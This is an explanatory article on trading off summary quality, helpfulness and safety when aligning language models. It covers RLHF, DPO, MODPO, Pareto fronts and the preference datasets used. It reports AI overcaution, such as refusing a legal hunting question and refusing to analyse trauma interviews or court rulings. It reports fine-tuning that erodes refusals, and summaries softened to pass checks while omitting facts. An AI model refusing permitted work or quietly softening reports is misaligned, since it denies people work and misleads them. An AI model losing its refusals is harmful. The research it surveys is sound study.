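# Trading off summary quality, helpfulness and safety when aligning language models

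## What does it mean to align a language model to several objectives?

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. Aligning the model means training it further so that its responses fit what people want from it, and people usually want several things at once. For example, an assistant that summarises web pages should cover the important points, keep the summary short, add nothing the page does not support, and leave out dangerous content such as a recipe for poison. Each aim that developers use to train or judge a model is an *objective*.

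Objectives can conflict even on a mild question. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) trained a model to answer under different balances of helpfulness and harmlessness, then asked it which animals people can hunt for fun. When only helpfulness counted, the model listed deer, ducks, geese and many others. When the two objectives counted equally, it gave much the same list and added advice to check local laws and get a licence. When only harmlessness counted, it replied that it could not answer, which sacrificed a lot of helpfulness for safety on a question about a legal pastime.

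Researchers described alignment as a problem with several objectives before today's assistants existed. In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) examined the ethical, legal and safety frameworks proposed for constraining AI, and found that all of them require a decision-maker to consider several factors that may conflict. The usual theory of rational choice maximises the expected value of one number, which Vamplew and colleagues argued gives too little support for such decisions. They proposed keeping a separate utility for each factor and choosing between actions by a non-linear rule. Much of the later work on language models nonetheless adds the objectives into a single number, a step called *scalarisation*, which has its own limitations.

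### Learning from comparisons

Summarisation was an early test case for training on human judgements. Developers had mostly trained summarisers to imitate human-written summaries. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues objected that imitation treats an invented fact and a harmless choice of synonym as the same kind of error. They asked people to compare summaries instead. Each comparison produces a *preference pair*, which consists of two responses to one prompt and a label showing which is better on a given objective.

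Their method, now known as *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), first uses the pairs to train a *reward model*, a second model that gives any response a score. The Bradley-Terry model usually links these scores to human choices. It sets the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference between scores matters, so a response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, whatever the two scores are.

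The second step trains the language model itself. In this setting researchers call it a *policy*, written $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$: a rule, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, that gives each response $y$ a probability. Training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right).$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the *reference model* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model before preference training. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that distance is penalized. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on, since the reward model's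 scores are unreliable for text unlike its training data. So even RLHF with one objective trades off reward against distance from the reference model.

The method worked well on summaries. People preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times its size.

Two years later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same approach, RLHF, to OpenAI's GPT-3 across a wide range of instructions. Human labellers strongly preferred the resulting model, but it did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including the reading-comprehension sets SQuAD and DROP and a French-to-English translation task. The paper called this an "alignment tax". Mixing the RLHF updates with updates on the original pretraining text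 greatly reduced the losses without weakening the labellers' preference. At least part of the tax therefore came from the training recipe, so a drop in one objective alongside a gain in another does not by itself show that the two are incompatible.

### The DPO loss

RLHF requires a separate reward model and a delicate reinforcement-learning stage. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without both. Their starting point is that the RLHF problem has an exact solution for any reward:

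$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The best policy is the reference model with each response made more or less likely according to its reward. The trouble is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response, which is too expensive to estimate in practice. Solving the equation for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. Since Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a loss, a quantity for training to make small, that depends on the policy alone:

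$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

From the inside out:

- The first fraction compares the probability of the preferred response $y^+$ under the policy with its probability under the reference model. It equals 1 when training starts, because the two models are then usually the same.
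- The second fraction does the same for the rejected response $y^-$. Subtracting its logarithm from the first shows how far training has shifted the policy towards the preferred response relative to the rejected one.
- $\beta$ is the same number as in RLHF. It converts that shift into a difference in reward.
- $\sigma$ turns the difference into the probability that the policy's implied rewards give to the human's choice, and $-\log$ makes the loss large when that probability is low. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the preference pairs.

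Suppose training has doubled the probability of $y^+$ and halved that of $y^-$. The difference between the logarithms is then $\log 4$, or about 1.39. With $\beta=1$, the implied probability of the human's choice is 0.80, and the loss for this pair has dropped from 0.69 to 0.22. With $\beta=0.1$, the same shift gives a probability of only 0.53 and a loss of 0.63, so training keeps increasing the difference and the policy moves further from the reference model. The formula has no explicit penalty, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the constraint enters through $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

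Each training step makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, with the largest effect on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this emphasis, the model's output could degenerate.

The simplest way to extend alignment to several objectives is to give each objective its own labels and its own loss. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for the quality and conciseness of summaries. People judged which summary in each pair was better, and the shorter one automatically counted as more concise. In 60% of the pairs, the better summary was the longer one. For such a pair, making the longer summary more likely lowers the quality loss but raises the conciseness loss. This is the most basic form of *gradient conflict*, in which a training step that improves one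 objective worsens another.

### Weights, dominance and the Pareto front

Developers have to decide how much each objective should count. They usually express this decision as a set of *weights*, non-negative numbers that sum to 1. A developer might give harmlessness 0.8 and helpfulness 0.2. The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer-service application that emphasises safety and an educational tool that emphasises reasoning and factual accuracy. The weights describe the balance the developer wants, which the trained model may or may not achieve.

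Some comparisons need no weights. One model *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A model is *Pareto optimal* if no available model dominates it, and the *Pareto front* is the set of outcomes that the Pareto-optimal models reach. On the front, no objective can improve without another getting worse. Consider four imaginary summarisers, scored from 0 to 100 with higher scores better:

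| Summariser | Quality | Safety | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 50 | On the front |
| B | 75 | 75 | On the front |
| C | 55 | 90 | On the front |
| D | 70 | 60 | Dominated by B |

Nobody who cares only about these two scores has a reason to choose D, because B is better on both. Choosing among A, B and C takes a judgement about what matters. If the choice goes to the highest weighted average, a weight of 0.8 on quality selects A, equal weights select B, and a weight of 0.2 on quality selects C. No weights select D. (The converse fails: some fronts contain points that no weighted average would ever select.)

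A fifth summariser with 75 for quality and 70 for safety would tie with B on one score and score lower on the other, so B would dominate it. But no summariser would score higher on both, so the fifth would still be *weakly* Pareto optimal.

The front is easy to see with four candidates, but researchers comparing dozens of trained models on three or more objectives need numerical measures. One such measure is *hypervolume*, the area or volume of outcomes that a front dominates, measured from a chosen reference point.

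### Optimal and critical

Training does not choose from a list of finished models. It starts from one setting of perhaps billions of parameters and takes small steps, using each loss's gradient, the direction in which that loss rises fastest. The process can stall at a point where no small step improves every objective, so far as the gradients show. Such a point is *Pareto critical*; many papers say Pareto stationary. Formally, $\theta$ is Pareto critical if no direction $d$ satisfies $\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)^\top d<0$ for every objective $i$. Equivalently, there are non-negative numbers $\lambda_i$ summing to 1 for which

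$$\sum_i\lambda_i\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)=0.$$

With two objectives, a model is Pareto critical when the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or when one of them is zero. This is a weak condition, because a model whose quality loss has zero gradient meets it however bad its safety is.

Every Pareto-optimal point is Pareto critical, provided the losses are smooth and the parameters are unconstrained. But a Pareto-critical point need not be Pareto optimal. For example, a model might have one adjustable parameter and two losses, each with a shallow minimum at 0 and a deeper one at 5. Both slopes are zero at 0, so that point is critical, but both losses are lower at 5. *Unleashing the Power of Multi-Task Learning* (2024) compares this to ordinary training, where a point with zero slope need not be the lowest one.

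A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, with no separate valleys to get stuck in. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Hu, Ho and Yu, 2026) restates the standard result that if all the losses are convex, every critical point is at least weakly Pareto optimal, and if all are strictly convex, every critical point is fully Pareto optimal. But the losses of large neural networks are not convex in their parameters. *MultiBalance* (2024), a paper on recommendation systems, states that finding Pareto-optimal points is in general impossible without some such assumption.

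Training methods are therefore guaranteed only to approach critical points. Hu and colleagues proved that a broad family of methods does so at a rate of $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps, which is the best possible rate in general. The method that Chen, Li and colleagues propose for language models has the same kind of guarantee, for points that are critical both for the separate losses and for their weighted sum. The "Pareto front" that researchers plot for a method shows the best of the models they trained, so a better model may exist. The scores often come from judges that were not used in the training loss.

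### The two main datasets

Most of the evidence on these trade-offs comes from two collections of preference pairs. The first, Reddit TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), contains posts from the discussion site Reddit and the summaries their posters wrote. Stiennon and colleagues filtered about 3 million posts down to 123,169, keeping only those with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). They also released 64,832 human comparisons between pairs of summaries. In one post, a nervous 20-year-old asks for tips before a first date at the beach. One model's summary mentions the date and the beach but omits that it is the writer's first date. Another model's longer summary includes that detail, a bicycle ride and the writer's nerves.

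A weakness of the labels in this example is that they mix quality with length, even before anyone chooses how to weight quality against conciseness. The labellers judged how well a summary conveys the post to someone who cannot read it, and a longer summary has more room to do that. The models trained on these judgements learned to write longer summaries. After a correction for length, the share of people's judgements that preferred the best model's summaries to the posters' own fell by about 5 points, to roughly 65%. The labels are fairly consistent, though. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

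The second collection, *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), deals with harm. A language model gave several answers to each of a set of questions that people had written to provoke bad behaviour from a chatbot. Crowdworkers first checked each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, self-harm and privacy violation. They then ranked the answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A detailed recipe for methamphetamine ranks high for helpfulness and very low for harmlessness. The larger release covers 16,851 prompts and has 361,903 comparisons for each objective.

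These labels are noisier. Crowdworkers agreed on whether an answer was safe about 82% of the time, but on only 62% of helpfulness comparisons and 61% of harmlessness comparisons, where random guessing would give 50%. Ji and colleagues also required the harmlessness ranking to place every safe answer above every unsafe one.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) later introduced a related dataset of 166,800 comparisons, labelled by people and AI together, with 19 harm categories and three levels of severity. It offers two kinds of preference label: separate ones for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a single one in which the annotator has traded the two off. Training on the separate labels gave better results. One model's answers beat those it gave before this training on harmlessness in 94.0% of comparisons, against 88.6% with the single label. The separate labels also led to slightly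 better results on helpfulness. But the two runs used different training algorithms too, so the labels may not explain all of the improvement.

Results "on BeaverTails" do not always use the same labels. Chen, Li and colleagues took their labels from PKU-SafeRLHF. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) used a subset of 10,000 examples and, for some experiments, replaced the human labels with labels from reward models. The Reddit comparisons have no harm labels, and the BeaverTails prompts are provocative questions rather than documents to summarise. A front drawn from either dataset alone therefore cannot show how much summary quality a safer summariser would lose.

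## Do summary quality and safety conflict?

Published fronts usually leave open whether summary quality and safety conflict, even when one team works with both datasets. Chen and colleagues drew fronts on the Reddit posts for quality against conciseness and for quality against *faithfulness*, which means that a summary adds nothing the source does not support. Their safety fronts plot helpfulness against harmlessness on the BeaverTails prompts. Lee and colleagues similarly traded off summary quality and faithfulness on Reddit posts, and harmlessness, helpfulness and humour on questions to an assistant.

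The fronts for helpfulness and safety don't show whether summary quality conflicts with safety, because helpfulness and summary quality are defined differently. Lee and colleagues told their model that a helpful response is "thorough, professional, fact-rich" and detailed, and that a good summary states the main point "briefly and clearly", so a text could do very well on one and badly on the other. The prompts also differ, since any harmful material in a summarization task is usually in the document rather than the request.

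The evidence on summary quality and safety therefore has to come from other experiments, which test for two kinds of conflict. The better of two responses to a prompt may also be the more harmful one, or training a model to summarise may make it more likely to answer dangerous questions that have nothing to do with summaries.

### How often do two objectives pick different winners?

A simple measure of conflict between two objectives in a set of responses is how often the response that is better on one objective is worse on the other. Chen and colleagues found that quality and conciseness conflicted in 60% of their 92,858 Reddit pairs. Random rankings would give 50%, so the conflict is real but moderate. The figure also depends on a crude definition of conciseness, under which the summary with fewer words is always more concise, even if it rambles.

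Lee and colleagues made a similar count using reward models instead of labels. They had a model not yet trained towards either objective write responses, scored each response with two reward models, and counted how often both reward models put a pair in the same order. They also calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. The table adds the quality and conciseness labels for comparison. HH-RLHF is a collection of chatbot conversations from the AI company Anthropic.

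| Objectives | Data | Same winner | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | HH-RLHF | 26.0% | −0.65 |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | BeaverTails | 26.1% | −0.66 |
| Humour and helpfulness | BeaverTails | 35.6% | −0.43 |
| Humour and helpfulness | HH-RLHF | 38.3% | −0.35 |
| Quality and conciseness | Reddit TL;DR | 40% | – |
| Quality and faithfulness | Reddit TL;DR | 43.6% | −0.19 |

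In about three out of four pairs of answers, the more helpful answer is the less harmless one. Summary quality and faithfulness are nearly independent, though the better summary is slightly more likely to be the less faithful one.

Some of the disagreement between harmlessness and helpfulness may come from the reward models used to score them. Lee and colleagues noticed that policies trained heavily for harmlessness on HH-RLHF refused innocuous questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The harmlessness reward model gave these refusals high scores, while a second harmlessness model not used in training gave them low ones. Lee and colleagues consider BeaverTails free of this problem because its prompts are harmful and should be refused. This is overstated, since BeaverTails also contains the question about which animals people can hunt for fun. The same two reward models scored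 both datasets, so the 26% figure reflects these models as well as the objectives.

### Why near-independent objectives leave little to trade

An idealised case shows what the correlations mean for a front. Suppose that the reference model's responses to a prompt have scores on objectives A and B that follow bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that the correlation between them is $\rho$. Give weight $w$ to A and $1-w$ to B, and train with the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model. The exact solution of the RLHF problem then changes the average scores by

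$$\Delta_A=\frac{w+\rho(1-w)}{\beta},\qquad \Delta_B=\frac{(1-w)+\rho w}{\beta}.$$

In each formula, the part without $\rho$ is the gain from training on that objective and the part with $\rho$ is the side effect of training on the other. As $w$ goes from 0 to 1, the outcomes trace a straight front of length $\sqrt{2}(1-\rho)/\beta$. With $\beta=1$, and treating the measured rank correlations as ordinary ones, the numbers are:

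| Correlation | All weight on A | Equal weights | Length of front |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.65 (harmlessness and helpfulness) | A +1.00, B −0.65 | +0.18 each | 2.33 |
| −0.19 (quality and faithfulness) | A +1.00, B −0.19 | +0.41 each | 1.68 |
| 0 (no relation) | A +1.00, B 0.00 | +0.50 each | 1.41 |

At a correlation of −0.65, training for helpfulness alone reduces harmlessness well below its starting level. At −0.19, this side effect is small, and weighting the objectives equally improves each more than twice as much as at −0.65. Most of the remaining trade-off arises because training can move the model only a limited distance from the reference model. Any of that distance used to improve quality can't be used to improve faithfulness, even if the two objectives don't conflict.

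So near-independence makes a front shorter, by a bit over a quarter in this example. Lee and colleagues' summarisation results were more extreme. With their main quality scorer, many choices of weights gave outcomes that other choices dominated. When they switched to a quality scorer built on the language model DeBERTa, the front of their steerable model, MAESTRO, collapsed to a single point. MAESTRO wrote nearly identical summaries whatever the weights. Even training a separate model for every set of weights spread the outcomes only slightly.

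Lee and colleagues' explanation for the collapse, that the two objectives are nearly independent, cannot be complete, because both quality scorers agree with the faithfulness scorer at almost the same rate, on 43.6% of pairs for the main scorer and 43.8% for the DeBERTa scorer. The quality scorers must differ in some other way, possibly in how widely their marks vary. If all of a model's summaries get about the same mark for quality, training has little basis for preferring one over another. And if the marks for one objective vary far more than the marks for the other, the more variable objective dominates the weighted sum at almost any weights.

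A short front is mostly good news for a developer, because one summariser can be close to the best available on both objectives. But it also makes summarisation a poor test of whether a method can handle severe conflict.

### What training on summaries does to refusals

The most direct evidence on summary quality and safety comes from fine-tuning on SAMSum, a dataset of chat conversations with human-written summaries. This fine-tuning only trains the model to imitate, by making the human summary of each conversation more likely. The data contains no harmful requests or refusals.

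The usual score for the resulting summaries is ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a model's summary shares with the human one. Let $P$ be the share of the model's words that appear in the human summary, and $R$ the share of the human summary's words that appear in the model's. ROUGE-1 is then $2PR/(P+R)$, usually multiplied by 100. If the human summary is "Anna will bring cake on Friday" and the model writes "Anna will bring wine on Friday", five of the six words match in each direction and the score is 83. Because ROUGE measures resemblance to the human summary, a summary with a wrong fact can still score well.

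To measure safety, researchers give the model a set of harmful requests and count how many it answers instead of refusing. Papers call this the attack success rate even when nobody has attacked the model, so "harmful compliance" is a clearer name here. The following results for two chat models are averages over three runs:

| Model | Training on SAMSum | ROUGE-1 | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
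| Llama-2-7B-Chat | None | 25.5 | 1.5% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Ordinary | 51.7 | 23.4% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Constrained | 50.1 | 3.2% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | None | 36.0 | 1.8% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | Ordinary | 51.5 | 2.0% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B-IT | Constrained | 51.9 | 2.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning doubled Llama's ROUGE score and made it about sixteen times as likely to comply with a harmful request. Gemma improved to the same ROUGE score with almost no change in harmful compliance, which suggests that better summaries don't require weaker safety.

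Constrained fine-tuning tries to keep the gain without the damage by protecting the start of each response. Whether a chat model refuses depends heavily on its first few words, so the method holds the first five tokens close to the original model and leaves the later ones much freer to change. It does this by multiplying the training signal from token $y_t$ by

$$2\sigma\left(-\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right).$$

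Here $\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}$ is the chat model before fine-tuning, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before $y_t$, and $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the method protects position $t$. The factor starts at 1. Suppose training then makes a token ten times as likely. For the second to fifth tokens, $\beta_t$ is 2, so the factor falls to 0.02 and training barely raises the token's probability any further. From the sixth token on, $\beta_t$ is 0.1 and the factor falls only to 0.89.

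On Llama, this protection lowered ROUGE by 1.6 points and prevented 20 of the 22 percentage points of added harmful compliance. The ordinary model writes slightly better summaries, so neither version is better on both measures, but most developers would readily choose the protected one. On Gemma, there was little added harmful compliance to prevent, and the protection did not lower ROUGE.

*Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) tested another protective method, DR-SFT, on the same data. DR-SFT brought harmful compliance on Llama-2-7B-Chat to 2.1%. On every model tested, it had the lowest harmful compliance of the methods compared, including constrained fine-tuning, and its summary scores remained competitive.

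The damage varies just as much among newer models. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small models on SAMSum, using both full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's parameters, and LoRA, which leaves them unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. They then gave each model 520 harmful requests and had another AI model score the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5.

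| Model | Before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.24 | 2.07 | 2.15 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.77 |

Springer and colleagues wrote that all their fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but Llama's score after LoRA contradicts this. Summaries are also not an especially risky kind of training data. Fine-tuning Qwen on 100 school maths problems did much more damage than fine-tuning it on SAMSum, with the maths problems leading to harmfulness scores of 3.63 after LoRA and 3.42 after full fine-tuning. For Llama, full fine-tuning on SAMSum did more damage (1.77) than full fine-tuning on the maths problems (1.38). The subject matter of the training data is evidently a poor guide to how much safety a model will lose.

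### Is gradient conflict to blame?

The obvious hypothesis is gradient conflict, in which each training step that improves the summaries also undoes a little of the safety training. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, using general instructions and answers from the Alpaca and Dolly datasets instead of summaries. The damage to safety was much larger than on SAMSum. Full fine-tuning on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples raised the harmful compliance of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 6.2% to 75.4%.

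Guo and colleagues then ranked the Alpaca examples by how strongly their gradients conflicted with safety, and fine-tuned on the 100 with the least conflict. They used two ranking methods and three versions of the model. Two of those versions had extra safety training and complied with no harmful requests before this fine-tuning. If gradient conflict were the main cause, the low-conflict examples should have been nearly harmless.

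| Version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Random examples | Least conflict, method 1 | Least conflict, method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| 256 extra safety examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| About 10,000 extra safety examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Choosing low-conflict examples reduced harmful compliance in five of the six comparisons and increased it in the sixth, but never brought it below 52%. So conflict seems to increase harmful compliance, but a model can lose most of its refusals even when there is little conflict.

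The test has a gap, however. The least conflicting examples in a collection may still conflict somewhat, and a single ranking cannot follow the gradients as they change during training. Springer and colleagues built a theory around that change. Suppose that safety depends on a few sensitive directions among the model's parameters, and that the fine-tuning gradient $g$ at first points at right angles to all of them. After a short training time $t$, the parameters have moved by approximately

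$$\theta(t)-\theta(0)\approx -t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}(\nabla g)\,g.$$

The first term is movement straight downhill, which has no component along the sensitive directions. The second comes from the curvature of the fine-tuning loss, which can turn the downhill direction towards the sensitive directions as the parameters move. Movement along them then grows with $t^2$, where $t$ is training time. The damage to safety grows with the square of that movement, or $t^4$, so doubling the training time in this early phase multiplies the damage by sixteen. Gradient conflict could therefore be absent on the first step and substantial later.

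Springer and colleagues call such damage inevitable, but their proof requires certain conditions, including that the curvature pushes towards the sensitive directions. Gemma's results on SAMSum suggest that the effect can be too small to matter. Springer and colleagues' experiments tested other parts of the theory, not the fourth-power law. They found that the sensitive directions are indeed few. How far a model had moved along them predicted its harmfulness fairly well after full fine-tuning, but not after LoRA.

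Guo and colleagues locate the damage in the model's last layers. They argue that a fine-tuned model still represents a request as harmful internally, but that this information no longer leads to a refusal. They tested this by copying the final layer's activity from the safe model into the damaged one while both processed the same harmful request. This restored 96.9% of the safe model's margin in favour of refusal words. A simpler test, which needed no retraining, gave similar results. When they made a damaged model begin its answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", harmful compliance fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another.

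A small number of safety examples can also repair the damage. Ten brought harmful compliance back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Most other test scores held up, although one version lost 10.6 points on a reading-comprehension test. LoRA helped less as the amount of fine-tuning data grew. With LoRA, harmful compliance in the standard Llama model was 2.4% after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000.

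None of these repairs was made to a summariser. But if a SAMSum model responds in the same way, its loss of safety is largely a side effect of how it was trained, much like the part of the alignment tax that OpenAI removed by mixing in pretraining text. Constrained fine-tuning also lowers ROUGE only slightly, so it is unlikely that a model has to give up much summary quality to keep refusing dangerous requests.

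### When the summary itself is the danger

Defining safety as avoiding harmful compliance leaves out the most common way a summary can hurt someone, which is by being wrong. If a hospital summary changed a dose of 5 mg to 50 mg, a scorer for dangerous or unethical content would not flag it, and ROUGE would barely drop. Only a comparison with the patient's record would expose the mistake. Because such a mistake could harm the patient, faithfulness is a safety objective for this kind of summary.

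Training for quality does not ensure faithfulness. Lee and colleagues measured a correlation of −0.19 between the two, so summaries with higher quality scores were, if anything, slightly less faithful. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because adding inferences that the source does not state can make a summary read as smoother and more informative.

Faithfulness also covers only what a summary says, not what it leaves out. If the hospital summary omits a drug allergy, everything in it may still be true. A developer who wants to catch dangerous omissions has to check for them separately, for instance by listing the facts a clinician must know and counting how many the summary contains.

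Safety training can directly reduce summary quality by making a model refuse to summarise a document, which is the most complete kind of omission. Some documents, such as court rulings and interviews with victims of violence, contain disturbing material for good reason. A good summary of one has to mention the violence, so an objective that rewards avoiding such content discourages good summaries.

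*Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) reports how often language models refused a closely related task, identifying themes in interviews with survivors of firearm violence. The models refused 44% of requests on average, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The most common justification was that the survivors' accounts were too graphic, even though the prompts explained that researchers were asking in order to identify themes. In some refusals, the model wrote that it would not discuss content that "promotes or glorifies violence".

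Explicit language and African American English almost always led to a refusal, especially when a speaker used the n-word, even though it was not derogatory in context. The study was partly about sexual risk among young Black men at high risk of violence, and the refusals kept much of the interview material on sexual risk out of the analysis.

*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) provides a benchmark for actual summaries. The researchers collected more than 15,000 documents from the criminal division of a Federal Supreme Court. They kept paragraphs of over 1,000 characters that contained at least one word from a list of obscene, sexual and violent terms, then selected the 100 most severe of the resulting 648 extracts. Of these, 89% contain sexual content or content involving minors, and the other 11% contain physical violence.

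The 100 extracts were chosen for their content, not for whether a model had refused them. A benchmark made of past refusals would exaggerate how often models refuse. Still, the vast majority of the rulings contain no sensitive material, so a refusal rate on these extracts applies to a court's most difficult passages, not to its normal workload.

A user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing. A model can also soften a summary, such as by writing "an incident" where a court ruling describes a rape. The softened version passes a test of faithfulness because it adds nothing unsupported, and it does well on harmlessness because it contains nothing graphic. It also wouldn't appear in a count of refusals. A judge of summary quality would have to compare the summary with the ruling to notice the problem.

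## What does a weighted sum of objectives do, and which trade-offs can it miss?

A developer can apply the chosen weights at two points in training. One option is to score every response on each objective and add up the weighted scores. The other is to compute a separate DPO loss from each objective's labels and add up the weighted losses. Papers call both methods linear scalarisation, but they generally produce different models.

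### Weighting the rewards

*Multi-objective RLHF* trains a reward model for each objective and then runs ordinary RLHF on the weighted reward $w\cdot r(x,y)=\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)$. The weights stay fixed during training, although *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) lists variants that adjust them.

The best policy has the same form as with one objective:

$$\pi^*_w(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_w(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{w\cdot r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

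To see why, solve this equation for the weighted reward, which gives $w\cdot r=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*_w}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}+\beta\log Z_w$, and substitute the result into the quantity that RLHF maximises. For a single prompt,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[w\cdot r\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z_w(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_w).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*_w$. So each set of weights has exactly one best policy.

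Suppose a full answer to a risky question scores 1 point higher than a cautious answer on helpfulness and 5 points lower on harmlessness. With weights of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, the full answer's weighted reward is lower by 0.2. If $\beta=1$, the best policy multiplies the odds of the full answer against the cautious one by $e^{-0.2}$, or 0.82. So even with 80% of the weight on helpfulness, training moves slightly towards caution, because the difference in harmlessness is so large. (The result depends on the scales of the two reward models as well as on the weights.)

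The formula doesn't provide a usable model, because $Z_w$ is again a sum over every possible response. The developer has to run reinforcement learning separately for every set of weights. In *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, one run on BeaverTails took 13.8 hours of GPU time, so a front with six sets of weights would take about 83 hours.

### MODPO

The same paper introduced *multi-objective direct preference optimisation* (MODPO), which aims for the same best policy without reinforcement learning. It needs preference pairs for one objective and reward models for the others. Take helpfulness pairs and a harmlessness reward model $r_s$, with weights $w_h$ and $w_s$. Solving the formula above for the helpfulness reward alone gives

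$$r_h(x,y)=\frac{1}{w_h}\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z_w(x)-w_s r_s(x,y)\right).$$

In a comparison of two answers $Z_w$ cancels, as in DPO. Let $y^+$ be the more helpful answer in a pair and $y^-$ the less helpful one, and write $\Delta_\theta$ for the shift that DPO also uses, $\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$. The loss is

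$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MODPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{w_h}\Delta_\theta-\frac{w_s}{w_h}\left(r_s(x,y^+)-r_s(x,y^-)\right)\right)\right].$$

The last part, the *margin*, corrects for the difference in harmlessness between the two answers. When all the weight is on helpfulness, the margin is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO.

For the two answers above, with equal weights and $\beta=1$, the expression inside $\sigma$ is $2\Delta_\theta+5$. The full answer is 1 point more helpful, so people prefer it for helpfulness 73% of the time. Over many such labels, the loss is smallest when $2\Delta_\theta+5=1$, or $\Delta_\theta=-2$. Training on helpfulness labels therefore makes the more helpful answer less likely, by the amount that the weighted reward implies ($0.5\times1-0.5\times5=-2$).

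MODPO took 4.0 GPU hours per model on BeaverTails, compared with 13.8 for multi-objective RLHF, and 9.4 compared with 34.0 on a question-answering task. When reward models supplied the BeaverTails labels, MODPO's fronts were at least as good overall, though RLHF did slightly better on harmlessness. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* suggests that this is because a model can become harmless simply by refusing, a behavior easily learned through reinforcement learning.

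Chen and colleagues object that MODPO needs separate reward models for different weights. This seems mistaken, since the weights appear only in the loss and the same harmlessness model can be used with every set of weights. But they are right that MODPO needs a reward model, and it still trains a new language model for each set of weights.
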